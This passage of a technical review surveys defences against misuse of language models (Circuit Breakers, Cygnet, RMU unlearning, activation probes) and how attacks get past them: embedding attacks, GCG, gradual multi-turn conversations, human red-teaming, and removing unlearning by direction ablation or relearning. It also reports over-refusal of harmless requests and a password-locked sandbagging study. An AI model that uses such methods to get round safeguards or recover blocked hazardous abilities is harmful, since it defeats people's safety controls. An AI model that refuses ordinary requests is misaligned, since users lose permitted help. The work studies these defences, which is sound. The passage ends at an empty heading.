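Cygnet is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the embedding attack succeeded against it 7.9% of the time, and the other nine attacks never succeeded. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on the average of the six knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9 against 68.8). The defence itself slightly reduces ability, so these gains presumably come from Cygnet's other training. Outsiders could not separate the effects of the defence from those of the other training, because Gray Swan did not release the weights.

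With Gray Swan's permission, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack Cygnet through its API in July and August 2024. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. The testers obtained harmful answers to 70.4% of the requests, mostly in conversations of several turns.

Cygnet's public chat interface also ended conversations after harmful content was detected. The API let them continue, and counting successes after the cutoff would raise the figure to 77.5%. The same testing pipeline reached 51.7% against the openly available RR model, so people found Cygnet easier to break than RR even though Cygnet had better automated scores.

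The human and automated figures are not directly comparable, because the human testers had several turns and could adapt, and the system prompt may have differed from the one in the original tests. But a different system prompt is unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 70.4%. The near-perfect scores reflected the attacks used in the original test more than any general resistance to misuse. Some testers also found Cygnet overcautious, and one reported that it refused to discuss simple, harmless subjects.

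### Reading activations instead of changing them

If harmful answers have recognisable internal states, developers could detect those states with just a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and stop the model when they appear. This approach doesn't change the model's weights, so comparing it with RR tests whether changing the representations has any benefit over monitoring them.

Zou and colleagues trained linear and small neural-network (MLP) probes on the same data as RR. If a probe flagged any token of an answer, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the probes' thresholds so that the probes refused about the same share of harmless WildChat requests as RR did.

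| Attack | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, MLP probe | Mistral, RR | Llama 3, linear probe | Llama 3, MLP probe | Llama 3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T | 27.5% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 18.0% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
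| Embedding attack | 16.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 17.2% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The averages are the means of the five rows, but the paper reports 19.0% for the linear probe on Mistral. RR did better overall, but the MLP probe came close on Mistral and beat RR against hand-written jailbreaks and embedding attacks. The probes had an advantage because no attacker optimised against them. GCG and the embedding attack targeted only the model's output.

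An outside researcher who had predicted that good probes would match RR reran the experiments with the released code in 2024. He judged the linear probes reasonable and accepted that RR had beaten them. He still expected probes to match RR if developers put as much effort into tuning them as Zou and colleagues had put into RR. He doubted that RR had any advantage beyond well-chosen training settings that transferred easily. In his trials, the Llama 3 model with RR usually refused harmful requests outright and seldom broke off mid-answer. Much of its protection may therefore come from recognising harmful prompts, although the name "circuit breakers" suggests that it interrupts harmful output.

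His rerun also showed how much the measured ASR for this defence depends on the judge. On 50 prompts, the ASR of embedding attacks was 50% to 56% when scored by an automated judge alone, compared with 9.6% in the original paper. He attributed the gap to the paper's manual check, which discarded the classifier's incorrect verdicts.

Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini, which is far larger than the models in the RR experiments, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the best probes performed about as well as a language-model classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further. But probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and none of the improvements helped much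 against adaptive attacks.

Anthropic reported stronger protection from a two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

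It is still unclear whether a probe can replace a text classifier. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared the two on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, measuring how often each rated a random harmful answer as more dangerous than a random safe one. Specialised text monitors scored at least 99.5%, while probes scored between 96.5% and 98.2% with much less computation.

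*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. A probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the general-purpose model Kimi K3. Both used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages about cyber misuse, which may explain much of its lead.

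These newer studies compare probes with text monitors, not with RR, so they do not settle the question from 2024. Probes and RR also suit different situations. An operator can adjust a probe's threshold or update the detector without retraining the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe. RR is part of the weights, so it at least comes with the download.

A newer approach uses probes to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a Llama 3 8B model, whose refusals had been removed, to produce activations that a harmfulness probe would score as safe. When the probe was fixed, it came to score the activations as safe, but the model kept giving harmful answers.

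In the earlier example, suppose a probe's score is the first entry of the activation minus 2, and training requires a score of −1 or less. Moving the activation from (3, 4) to (1, 4) satisfies the probe, which constrains only one direction, but the new activation still has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original. RR would give it a loss of 0.92, and training would keep turning it, because RR's loss depends on the direction of the whole vector.

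Updating the probe after every training step made harmful answers much less common, including under GCG and prefilling, while general ability stayed close to the original model's. The model rarely refused. It often treated a dangerous request as a harmless one instead, for example by answering a question about explosives with a cooking recipe. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness in the model's activations about as well as before, so developers could combine this training with a monitor.

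## How Circuit Breakers and RMU fared against attacks outside their original tests (July 2024 to 2026)

Gray Swan published its Circuit Breakers code and models in the summer of 2024, and outside researchers began attacking them within days. Most later tests targeted Circuit Breakers. RMU was tested mainly in a study where human attackers questioned a version of Llama 3 trained with RMU on hazardous biology.

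### A stronger embedding attack

Zou and colleagues had reported low success rates for embedding attacks, which need white-box access, against both of their RR models. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted these figures because in other areas of machine learning, an attacker with unlimited control over continuous inputs should always succeed. They reused the original code and the HarmBench classifier but improved the search. In the final version, they also collected 20 responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

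| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler do not give the number of requests. Their last row also uses a more generous measure of success than the others. If each response independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 responses would succeed for 88% of requests.

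Twenty responses also give the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. When the researchers read a small random sample, they found one false positive, but other responses to the same request were real jailbreaks. Three of 20 responses that the judge had marked as failures were successes. Judging errors therefore probably do not explain the 100% result. They may explain part of the earlier jump to around 50%, because Zou and colleagues discarded false positives by hand. The outside rerun of their experiments on Llama 3, scored only by an automated judge, also gave 50% to 56%.

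The result is weaker evidence about attackers who can only type, because they have to build their input from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding attack can place each input vector anywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions, where most points don't correspond to any token. The 100% success rate shows that the RR models can still write the harmful answers and that the original scores partly reflected a weak search, but not that any readable prompt would produce those answers.

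Schwinn and Geisler make a similar distinction. They call the threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models and use the attack as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. The attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which have no circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to RR. The result matters most for open models, although anyone with the weights could also fine-tune them.

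### Other openings, and harmless requests that sound dangerous

Another outside group attacked the Llama 3 RR model with methods that need the weights but produce an ordinary text prompt. These methods search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen compliant opening. The group tried different openings, and the fourth worked. They called this a moderate vulnerability.

The group had tested only one harmful request, and a critic objected that they had tuned the attack on the same request they used to evaluate it. The critic wanted to know how much extra work RR creates for an attacker. If GCG needed four times as many runs and still succeeded only occasionally, that would be a strong result for the defence. The group replied that they had called it a moderate vulnerability because a working opening was so easy to find. Another commenter argued that even one case is informative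 when judging a defence by its worst case. The group also thought that RR generalised better than most defences they had seen.

Their other attack used the model's internal activations to choose the words of the prompt. They reported that it broke the model easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. This is a case study with no success rate, but it is more relevant to text attackers than the embedding result. Finding such a prompt requires white-box access, but anyone can then type it into a hosted copy of the model.

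The same group found that RR made Llama 3 refuse many more harmless requests, raising its refusal rate on a sample from OR-Bench from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller increase on WildChat, so the group also tested 200 WildChat requests. GPT-4o judged which responses were refusals.

| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 5.5% |
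| Llama 3 8B with RR | 38.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The WildChat results roughly match the original paper's, but the group read the responses and found that most WildChat refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, which GPT-4o counted as refusing. RR's favourable comparison with Claude 3 Opus in the original paper is therefore weak evidence of how the RR model treats requests that merely sound harmful. On OR-Bench, it refused four times as often as Opus. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest, a collection of similar questions, in the retain set, but this evidently did not prevent these refusals.

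The group suspected that RR had made the model more sensitive to individual words. For example, the model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". One reader pointed out that the model was doing more than matching words, because it also correctly refused harmful requests that contained no such words, including requests in French. Another saw little harm in refusing a request that mentions illicit activity for no reason.

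The group answered that over-refusal and robustness are hard to separate. Any detector catches more harmful requests if it is allowed to flag more harmless ones, so some of the fall in attack success rate may come from the model being more cautious rather than better defended.

### Human attackers over several turns

Li and colleagues tested three open defences with the same procedure they had used on Cygnet in the summer of 2024. All the models were versions of Llama 3 8B. Two of the defences were latent adversarial training (LAT), which teaches a model to stay safe while an attacker disturbs its activations, and DERTA, which teaches it to switch to a refusal even partway through a harmful answer. The testers had black-box access through a chat window, so they could not see probabilities, edit the model's replies or prefill an answer. They could hold a conversation of any length within their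 30 minutes.

For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, including PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, on the same 240 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as broken in the combined figure if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human attackers | Six automated attacks combined | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
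| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

RR held up better than the other defences, but people still broke it on more than half of the requests. A successful attempt took 13.9 minutes on average. An attempt counted as a success only if human reviewers approved it and GPT-4o then agreed. GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the approved successes against RR. Without that filter, the attack success rate would have been about 58%.

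The difference between 8.3% and 51.7% does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. The human attackers were also experienced, could change tactics, and could choose between three settings for how random the replies were. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn, but Li and colleagues never limited a group of testers to a single message, so some of those requests might have succeeded without the extra turns. Two of the automated attacks had an advantage over the humans because they used gradients, which no chat user has.

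The team published 537 of the successful conversations, averaging 5.4 prompts each, after removing sensitive material and all the models' replies. In a survey, testers described the RR model's garbled text as its most distinctive obstacle. Once it appeared, they usually had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. The same behaviour would affect an ordinary user who raised a sensitive subject by accident.

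RMU needed a different test because it targets knowledge. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B themselves and turned 43 WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Most testers had no training in biology and struggled to finish in half an hour, so they worked without a time limit and spent 240 hours in total. People graded the answers because the HarmBench judging instructions do not suit technical biology.

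The human attack success rate (ASR) against RMU was 25.6 percentage points above that of the six automated attacks combined and 39.6 points above that of the best single attack. It was also lower than every human result on HarmBench. It must therefore lie between 39.6% and 51.7%, or roughly 17 to 22 of the 43 questions. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers with a background in biology would do better.

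One tester found RMU very resistant to the usual tactics but weaker against conversations that built up gradually. Another, describing what seems to be the same model as "the virology defence", complained that its answers could turn into gibberish once they mentioned disease, even when the question was as general as what doctors do. This fits the earlier evidence that RMU damages knowledge close to the forget set.

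### Why a gradual conversation can get through

These attacks can be automated, so they don't require a skilled human. Bullwinkel and colleagues automated Crescendo, a black-box attack that approaches a harmful request step by step. One language model conducted the conversation, for up to ten turns, and another judged whether the final answer met written criteria. They ran 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The ASR was 64.2% against the original Llama 3 and 54.2% against the RR model, a relative reduction of 16%. In the original single-turn tests, RR had reduced Llama 3's average ASR by 90%.

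The results varied widely between goals. RR cut the ASR for a manual on making petrol bombs from 55.6% to 7.1%, but barely changed the ASR for a methamphetamine recipe, which stayed at about 23%. Some of these percentages are impossible with 20 attempts, so a few attempts were evidently not counted. The figure for any one goal therefore rests on very little data. The automated scores sometimes differed from what the researchers considered a success, so for their study of activations they carried out five attacks by hand and checked the answers themselves.

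That study showed that the same harmful answer looked less harmful in the model's activations when more of the conversation came before it. The researchers suggest that this happens because no single message in a gradual conversation states the harmful aim. In their explanation, each request seems harmless in context, so the model stays in the region of activation space that it uses for harmless text, and it answers. Its answer then becomes part of the context for the next request. By the last turn, the conversation contains enough to work out what the user wants, but the model has never entered the state that would trigger a refusal or RR's disruption.

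The model's own replies can contribute to this. When the researchers hid the earlier replies from the final answer, the classifier labelled more of the answer as harmful in some conversations, including the one about methamphetamine. In others, hiding them made little difference, which suggests the user's messages had more influence. The original Llama 3 showed the same drift towards harmless activations, so RR did not create the weakness.

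The training loss explains why RR did not remove it either. The forget term covers only the circuit breaker set, whose requests and answers are short and single-turn, while the retain term penalises any change to the activations of ordinary conversation. If a harmful answer at the end of a long conversation produces activations close to ordinary ones, the retain term helps keep them unchanged.

Suppose activations have two entries and training multiplies them by a matrix M with rows (1, 0.25) and (0, −0.75). A token in a harmful answer to a direct request has the activation (3, 4). M changes it to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the original. A token in ordinary conversation has the activation (5, 0), which M leaves unchanged. Both terms of the loss are zero, so training is complete.

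Now suppose the same harmful token has the activation (5, 1) when it follows a long, harmless-looking conversation. M maps it to (5.25, −0.75), changing its direction by only 19°. The cosine similarity, and therefore the RR loss for this token, would be 0.94, but training never calculates this loss because the conversation is not in the training data.

Developers could add harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set. In the example, however, any matrix that turned (5, 1) by 90° and left (5, 0) unchanged would also move a harmless activation at (5, 0.5) by at least half its length. A real model has thousands of dimensions and many nonlinear steps, so it may be able to separate harmful from harmless activations better. But the forget and retain terms conflict more when harmful conversations are closer to harmless ones, which raises the risk of refused or garbled answers in ordinary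 use.

Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard, a detector that reads a model's activations and blocks suspicious prompts without changing the weights. It reduced the success of 11 of 13 attacks by at least 96% on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The exceptions were an attack that translates requests and ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack whose success fell by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3. Multi-turn attacks therefore seem to be a problem for defences that read activations as well as for those that change them.

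### Conflicting retests in 2025 and 2026

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Circuit Breakers and 11 other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attack, which writes ordinary text, reached a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, and they checked the successes by hand. This is much stronger evidence about attackers who can only send text than the embedding attack is. However, they assumed an attacker with a large computing budget and did not try to measure how much extra effort the defence forces on attackers.

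They attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks. That explanation fits some of the other defences better than Circuit Breakers, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid depending on known attacks.

The 2026 retests used fixed, general-purpose attacks and gave conflicting results on whether Circuit Breakers helps Llama 3 at all. Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o scored the answers, the moderation model LlamaGuard scored them again, and people settled disagreements. Most of the attacks were black-box, and none was GCG. Xu and colleagues report the relative reduction in ASR for each attack. The approximate ASRs with Circuit Breakers in the table are calculated from those reductions and the undefended rates.

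| Attack | Mistral 7B, undefended | Mistral 7B, Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B, undefended | Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied templates (GPTFuzzer) | 85% | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 60% | 19% | 39% | 2% |
| Guided by output probabilities (LLM-Adaptive) | 91% | 9% | 97% | 10% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 80% | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Request inside a harmless-looking task (ReNeLLM) | 91% | 29% | 66% | 26% |
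| Request written as code (CodeAttacker) | 73% | 14% | 58% | 41% |
| Multi-turn conversation (ActorBreaker) | 76% | 28% | 68% | 51% |
| Average of all 13 | 62% | 17% | 42% | 12% |

Circuit Breakers lowered the ASR of every attack on both models. The average fell by about 73% on Mistral and 70% on Llama 3, compared with 87% and 90% in the original paper. On Llama 3, the defence did worst against the multi-turn attack and requests written as code. Chua and colleagues had found that, in a closely related Llama model, code requests produce harmful answers in a separate region of activation space. This may explain the weakness to code on Llama 3, but it may not apply to every model, since code was much less of a problem on Mistral.

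By contrast, *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) reported that Llama 3 gave fewer safe answers with Circuit Breakers than without a defence when attacked with GCG, which needs white-box access. The paper used Circuit Breakers as a comparison for its own method, which strengthens the parts of a model involved in refusing. Llama Guard classified the answers to 100 attack prompts. With Circuit Breakers, the share classified as safe fell from 84% to 65% for Llama 3 but rose from 44% to 74% for Mistral.

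The two studies may have tested different models. Chu and colleagues do not name the checkpoint (set of trained weights) used in their comparison. They also describe Circuit Breakers as mapping harmful inputs to a predefined refusal direction, but the RR loss does not specify a target direction. They may have used the released model and described it loosely, or trained a different version.

Judging errors are another possible cause. A moderation model may mark an RR model's answer as unsafe because it opens compliantly, even if the rest is nonsense. Under the HarmBench instructions, such an answer would probably not count as a successful attack. These errors would matter more on Llama 3, because its undefended version already resisted most of the GCG prompts. The two defended models had fairly similar safety rates (65% and 74%), but the undefended models differed much more (84% and 44%),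 so the same defence seems harmful on one and helpful on the other.

The baseline also varies within the paper. Undefended Llama 3's safety rate under GCG ranges from 72% to 84% across experiments, and averaged 80.2% over five repeated runs. With 100 prompts per model, the difference between 84% and 65% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. Against the lowest baseline, 72%, the gap would be only 7 points, which chance could easily produce.

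The studies used different attacks, so their results can differ, but this does not explain the fall on Llama 3. Other researchers found the released RR version of that model very robust to GCG. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.5%, and Li and colleagues measured 2.9% on 240 requests, with both GPT-4o and a human reviewer confirming each success. Chu and colleagues' result corresponds to an ASR of 35%.

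Their requests came from a different collection, AdvBench, and their GCG search may have been stronger. But a stronger search would also have made the undefended model less safe. An unusual checkpoint, or garbled answers wrongly marked as unsafe, seems more likely than a real loss of safety from RR. Reading the 35 answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe would help show which explanation is right.

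GCG results are a poor guide to other attacks. In the same paper, LAT reached a 100% safety rate on Llama 3 under GCG, but two years earlier human testers had jailbroken a LAT version of that model on three quarters of HarmBench requests.

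## Whether harmful ability is removed or only blocked (2024 to 2026)

A defence that stops a jailbreak may have removed the harmful ability from the model's weights or only blocked the usual routes to it. Researchers cannot tell which from refusals or garbled text alone, so they try to find out with probes, edits to activations and further fine-tuning.

| Test | If the ability is gone | If the ability is blocked |
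|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations | Finds no answer at any layer | May find the answer, unless the block acts before the model has worked it out |
| Edit to activations that carries no information about the question | Cannot restore correct answers | Can restore them if it clears the block |
| Fine-tuning on text that lacks the answers | Cannot restore the missing facts | Can restore facts that the new text never mentions |

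Probes are the weakest of these tests, because a block in an early layer can leave nothing for them to detect. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies mainly on the other two. It counts unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on text that has little to do with the removed knowledge. Neither method could teach the model the answers, so any knowledge recovered this way must already have been in the weights.

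### Clearing the noise from RMU

Li and colleagues found that probes could read almost nothing from RMU models. In the summer of 2024, two other researchers compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU version on hazardous prompts. Starting at the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, the RMU model's activations differed sharply from the original model's and had much larger norms. They averaged this difference to get one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed both from the RMU model's activations.

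If u is a direction of length 1, this edit replaces each activation h with h − (h · u)u. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4), u is (0.8, 0.6), and RMU has added 20u, giving (19, 16). The edit turns this into (−0.84, 1.12), the same result it would give for (3, 4). It removes the noise, along with whatever the original activation contained along u. That loss is one of two dimensions in this example, but only one of 4,096 in a model the size of Zephyr.

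After the edit, the RMU model mostly wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber. On one question, however, it fluently denied a fact that the original model had stated. The researchers concluded that much of RMU's effect was shallow but that part went deeper. They suspected that RMU had turned some useful MLP neurons into sources of noise. If so, removing the noise would not restore what those neurons had contributed. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

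Łucki and colleagues then recovered the rest of the biology score by computing a separate direction for each layer. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. They reported 54.2% with a single direction. So the biology knowledge that had seemed more deeply removed was still in the model, but a cruder edit could not recover all of it. Nobody has shown the same for cybersecurity, where the scores are more volatile.

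One of RMU's developers welcomed the 2024 analysis but replied that the original work had assumed a different kind of attacker. That attacker is a customer who fine-tunes the unprotected model through the company's interface. The company applies RMU afterwards, so the attacker cannot train or edit the protected model. The developer also wondered whether "unlearning" was still the right word for RMU, and thought "circuit breaking" might fit better.

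### RMU, NPO and DPO under the same tests

Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr with NPO and with DPO, which served as an example of ordinary safety training. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The logit lens is a probe that converts the activations of earlier layers into vocabulary scores, using the same step the model applies after its final layer.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
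| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Disabling a few weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Of the three methods, RMU made answers hardest to read with the logit lens, but it was also the easiest to undo. In the original Zephyr, the lens could read correct answers from layer 19. RMU scrambles the activations at layer 7, which stops the model from computing the answer. The poor logit lens results are therefore not evidence that the ability was removed.

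Less of the harmful ability returned with NPO than with RMU, and NPO's scores may overstate even that recovery. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that has regained only test-taking tricks could match NPO's 45% to 47%. Such tricks are less likely to explain RMU's 62% to 65%. NPO had also damaged general ability more, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

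Łucki and colleagues disabled only 0.9% of the weights for RMU and 2.0% for NPO, so the protection seems to depend on a small part of the network.

### Small changes on top of the old weights

Jain and colleagues had found something similar for refusal training, DPO and a form of unlearning that makes refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable. This unlearning method is closer to gradient ascent than to RMU or NPO. All three methods change a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is small and acts mainly on unsafe inputs. The output of ΔW pointed mostly in directions that W could not produce, which pushed safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters.

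In the simplest version, safety training changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW, which adds a fixed vector r, scaled by v · x, to the layer's output. Here x is the layer's input and v is a direction typical of unsafe inputs. If v · x is 1 for a plain harmful request and 0.05 for a disguised one, the output changes only a twentieth as much for the disguised request, so the layer processes it much as it did before safety training.

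Jain and colleagues also scaled ΔW up and down. Raising the scaling factor from 0 to 1 gradually separated safe from unsafe inputs, and raising it beyond 1 made the refusal-trained model more robust to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. These results are consistent with safety training adding a control to an otherwise intact model. But the checks on Llama are less clear-cut than the experiments with an artificial language, because they compared base models with their chat versions, which also differ in instruction training.

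### Relearning

Fine-tuning on hazardous text might teach a model the subject again. To rule this out, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* splits the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The researchers unlearned both parts, fine-tuned the model on the larger one and tested it on the smaller one. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking is similar to Representation Rerouting (RR), but it makes the MLP outputs, rather than the residual stream, orthogonal to the originals.

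| Subject | Original | RMU | RMU, relearned | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Dates of historical events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 27.0% | 51.5% |

On questions whose answers were not in the new training text, the models regained 59% to 94% of the accuracy they had lost. Some of this recovery may be repair of general damage, since RMU had also cut MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to as low as 45.5%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case where fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model without restoring the targeted knowledge. But it also reports that RMU did little general damage to Zephyr, and that accuracy there still rebounded by about 28 percentage points from near chance, the largest rebound in its tests on four models.

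*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains the rebound by how much activations vary in each direction. After T steps of relearning, the share of the original change that training reverses along a direction is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a positive constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it will reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning mostly moves activations along the high-variance directions, so it makes the very changes that are easiest to reverse. In the researchers' measurements, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions.

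The formula relies on a linear approximation of training, but it led to a partial fix. When a version of MLP Breaking avoided the main directions in both its loss and its weight updates, relearning raised biology accuracy from 22.8% to only 26.4%. MMLU accuracy stayed at 64.5%. The researchers did not test whether this version also resists jailbreaks.

Models unlearned with NPO usually recover the forgotten knowledge more slowly than those unlearned with RMU. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr models on ten examples from the biology forget set. The RMU model's accuracy rose to 48.4%, while NPO's unlearning weakened less. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) measures how short a prompt can make a model reproduce the forgotten text. NPO again ended with the least recovered content, while recovery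 under RMU rose sharply after ordinary weight updates.

Even when recovery is slower, most of the ability can still be recovered. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Zephyr a set of 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. NPO reduced the average score from 5.92 to 1.29. They then fine-tuned the model on general, publicly available information about related subjects, after checking that it did not contain the answers, and the score rose to 4.97. GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers and did not check every fact, so part of the gain may come from the model writing fluently again.

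Hu and colleagues suggest that losses such as NPO's make each word of an answer less probable but leave the associations between words intact. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B memorise lists of names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then making it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model again produced the full pair in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

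It is less clear how closely the new text must resemble the forgotten material. Łucki and colleagues described their examples as unrelated, and ten of them raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO. With 1,000, all the models recovered fully. *Beyond Forgetting*, by contrast, found that a few relevant samples restored all the lost ability but irrelevant ones did not work. The ten examples came from WMDP's retain data, which covers subjects such as general biology, so they may not have been entirely unrelated to the forgotten material.

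Hu and colleagues easily restored a model's multiple-choice accuracy after RMU but could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. Most of the evidence against RMU comes from multiple-choice tests, so an attacker would probably need longer to get usable text than that evidence suggests.

### Circuit Breakers

Attackers with embedding access had already obtained harmful answers from the RR models to every request tested without changing any weights, so the models evidently still had the ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested this more directly in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They trained models to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then used RR to disrupt the activations that appear when the password is absent. When they removed the LoRA adapter that RR had trained, the earlier password-locked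 behaviour returned, and they describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed".

Removing the adapter proves little on its own, because LoRA never alters the original weights and so removal always restores the original model. RepBend, Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, also trains only an adapter, so subtracting it would undo that defence too. With RR still in place, the model scored within four percentage points of its original accuracy when given the password. This result is more informative because it shows that RR had changed when the ability was available.

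The block was hard to bypass by other means. Le and colleagues' activation edit recovered 99% of the lost accuracy in models with only a password lock but none in the RR models, where fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They say the edit fails on RR models because RR's changes in later layers disrupt the activations again. The loss functions suggest another reason why RMU is easier to bypass. RMU's shared target gives an attacker a single direction to remove, and RR has no such target.

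Multiple-choice scores were misleading here too. On an RR model that another team had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy. When the model had to write its answers, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% if only coherent answers counted.

Longer fine-tuning defeats circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Le and colleagues' low figure for fine-tuning comes from a different task and probably from much less training, so it is weak evidence that circuit breaking would survive a determined attempt.

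### Who needs the ability to be gone

Whether a harmful ability is removed or only blocked is critical for a company that releases its weights, because anyone can fine-tune the downloaded model or edit its activations, and the company cannot recall it. A business that adapts the model to its own documents might disable the defence without noticing. An attacker can avoid the defence in the RR version of Llama 3 without modifying the model, because Meta's original is also public. The defence could protect an open model only if the undefended version stayed private.

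A blocked ability is less of a risk when a company serves its model only through an interface, because users cannot change the weights and the danger is mainly that some prompt gets past the block. The risk is greater if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, and Hu and colleagues point out that their attack would work through such a service. Applying RMU after the customer's training would avoid this, but the company would have to do so for every customer and check each time that RMU had not damaged what the model learned from that training.

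### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

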